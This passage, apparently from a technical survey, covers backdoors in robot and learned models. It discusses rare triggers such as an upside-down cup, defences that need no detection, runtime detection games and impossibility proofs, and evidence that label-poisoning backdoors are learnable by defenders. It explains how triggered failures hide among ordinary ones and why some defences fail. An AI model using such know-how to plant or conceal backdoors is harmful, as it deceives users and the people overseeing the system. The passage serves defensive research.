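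The theory also requires triggers to be extremely rare in normal data, but everyday objects are not that rare. If the trigger is an upside-down cup that appears in one kitchen scene in 500, a user who tests the robot in 1,500 scenes has a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once. The triggered failures would still be hard to recognise. If the robot normally fails 4% of the time, about three triggered failures would be mixed in with 60 ordinary ones.

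Goldwasser and colleagues discuss protections that don't require detection. A company could prove that it ran the training correctly, but this works only if the customer specifies the training and buys only computing power. Further training by the customer may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to the input can disable a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, so it helps little when the trigger is a full-sized cup.

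### Detection while the model runs

Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectability results concern a defender who examines a model without knowing any triggered input. A runtime monitor has an easier job because the trigger, if there is one, is in the current input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues analyse this case as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker starts with a normal function, receives a randomly chosen trigger and changes the function's output for that trigger. The altered function may differ from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of normal inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which it received.

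With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

$$1 - C\,d\,\varepsilon$$

as long as that exceeds one half. $C$ is a constant, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers the class of functions can produce. The defender learns the function's usual behaviour from small samples of normal inputs, predicts the answer for the suspicious input and repeats this many times. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

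An efficient detector exists for any class of functions that an efficient method can learn. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that, for general programs of moderate size, no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also assumes an efficient way to scramble programs so that two programs that behave identically can't be told apart once scrambled. Cryptographers have reason to believe such scrambling is possible, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes it as still impractical.

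Neither result transfers directly to robots. The encouraging result assumes a random trigger, whereas a real attacker chooses the trigger, such as the cup. Its guarantee is also probably vacuous for a network with billions of parameters, because $d$ is so large.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) finds that when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise any trigger that training can teach the model to recognise. In tests on four language models, the backdoored models told triggered from normal inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy when the secret rule was simple, and the defender reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed near 50%, so the poisoning had not produced a working backdoor.

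GoBA comes closest to this case because its attacker only publishes a dataset. FlipVLA falls outside it because it changes a model's stored weights directly. The defender also needs many labelled examples of the trigger, which a robot's owner doesn't have before the first attack. Kaneko treats collecting these examples as a separate problem.

Anyone watching the robot can see whether it did the task, for example whether the bowl is on the plate. This gives the robot's owner an advantage over the defender in Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, who has no independent way to know the right answer because the function's normal answers look random to anyone without a secret key.
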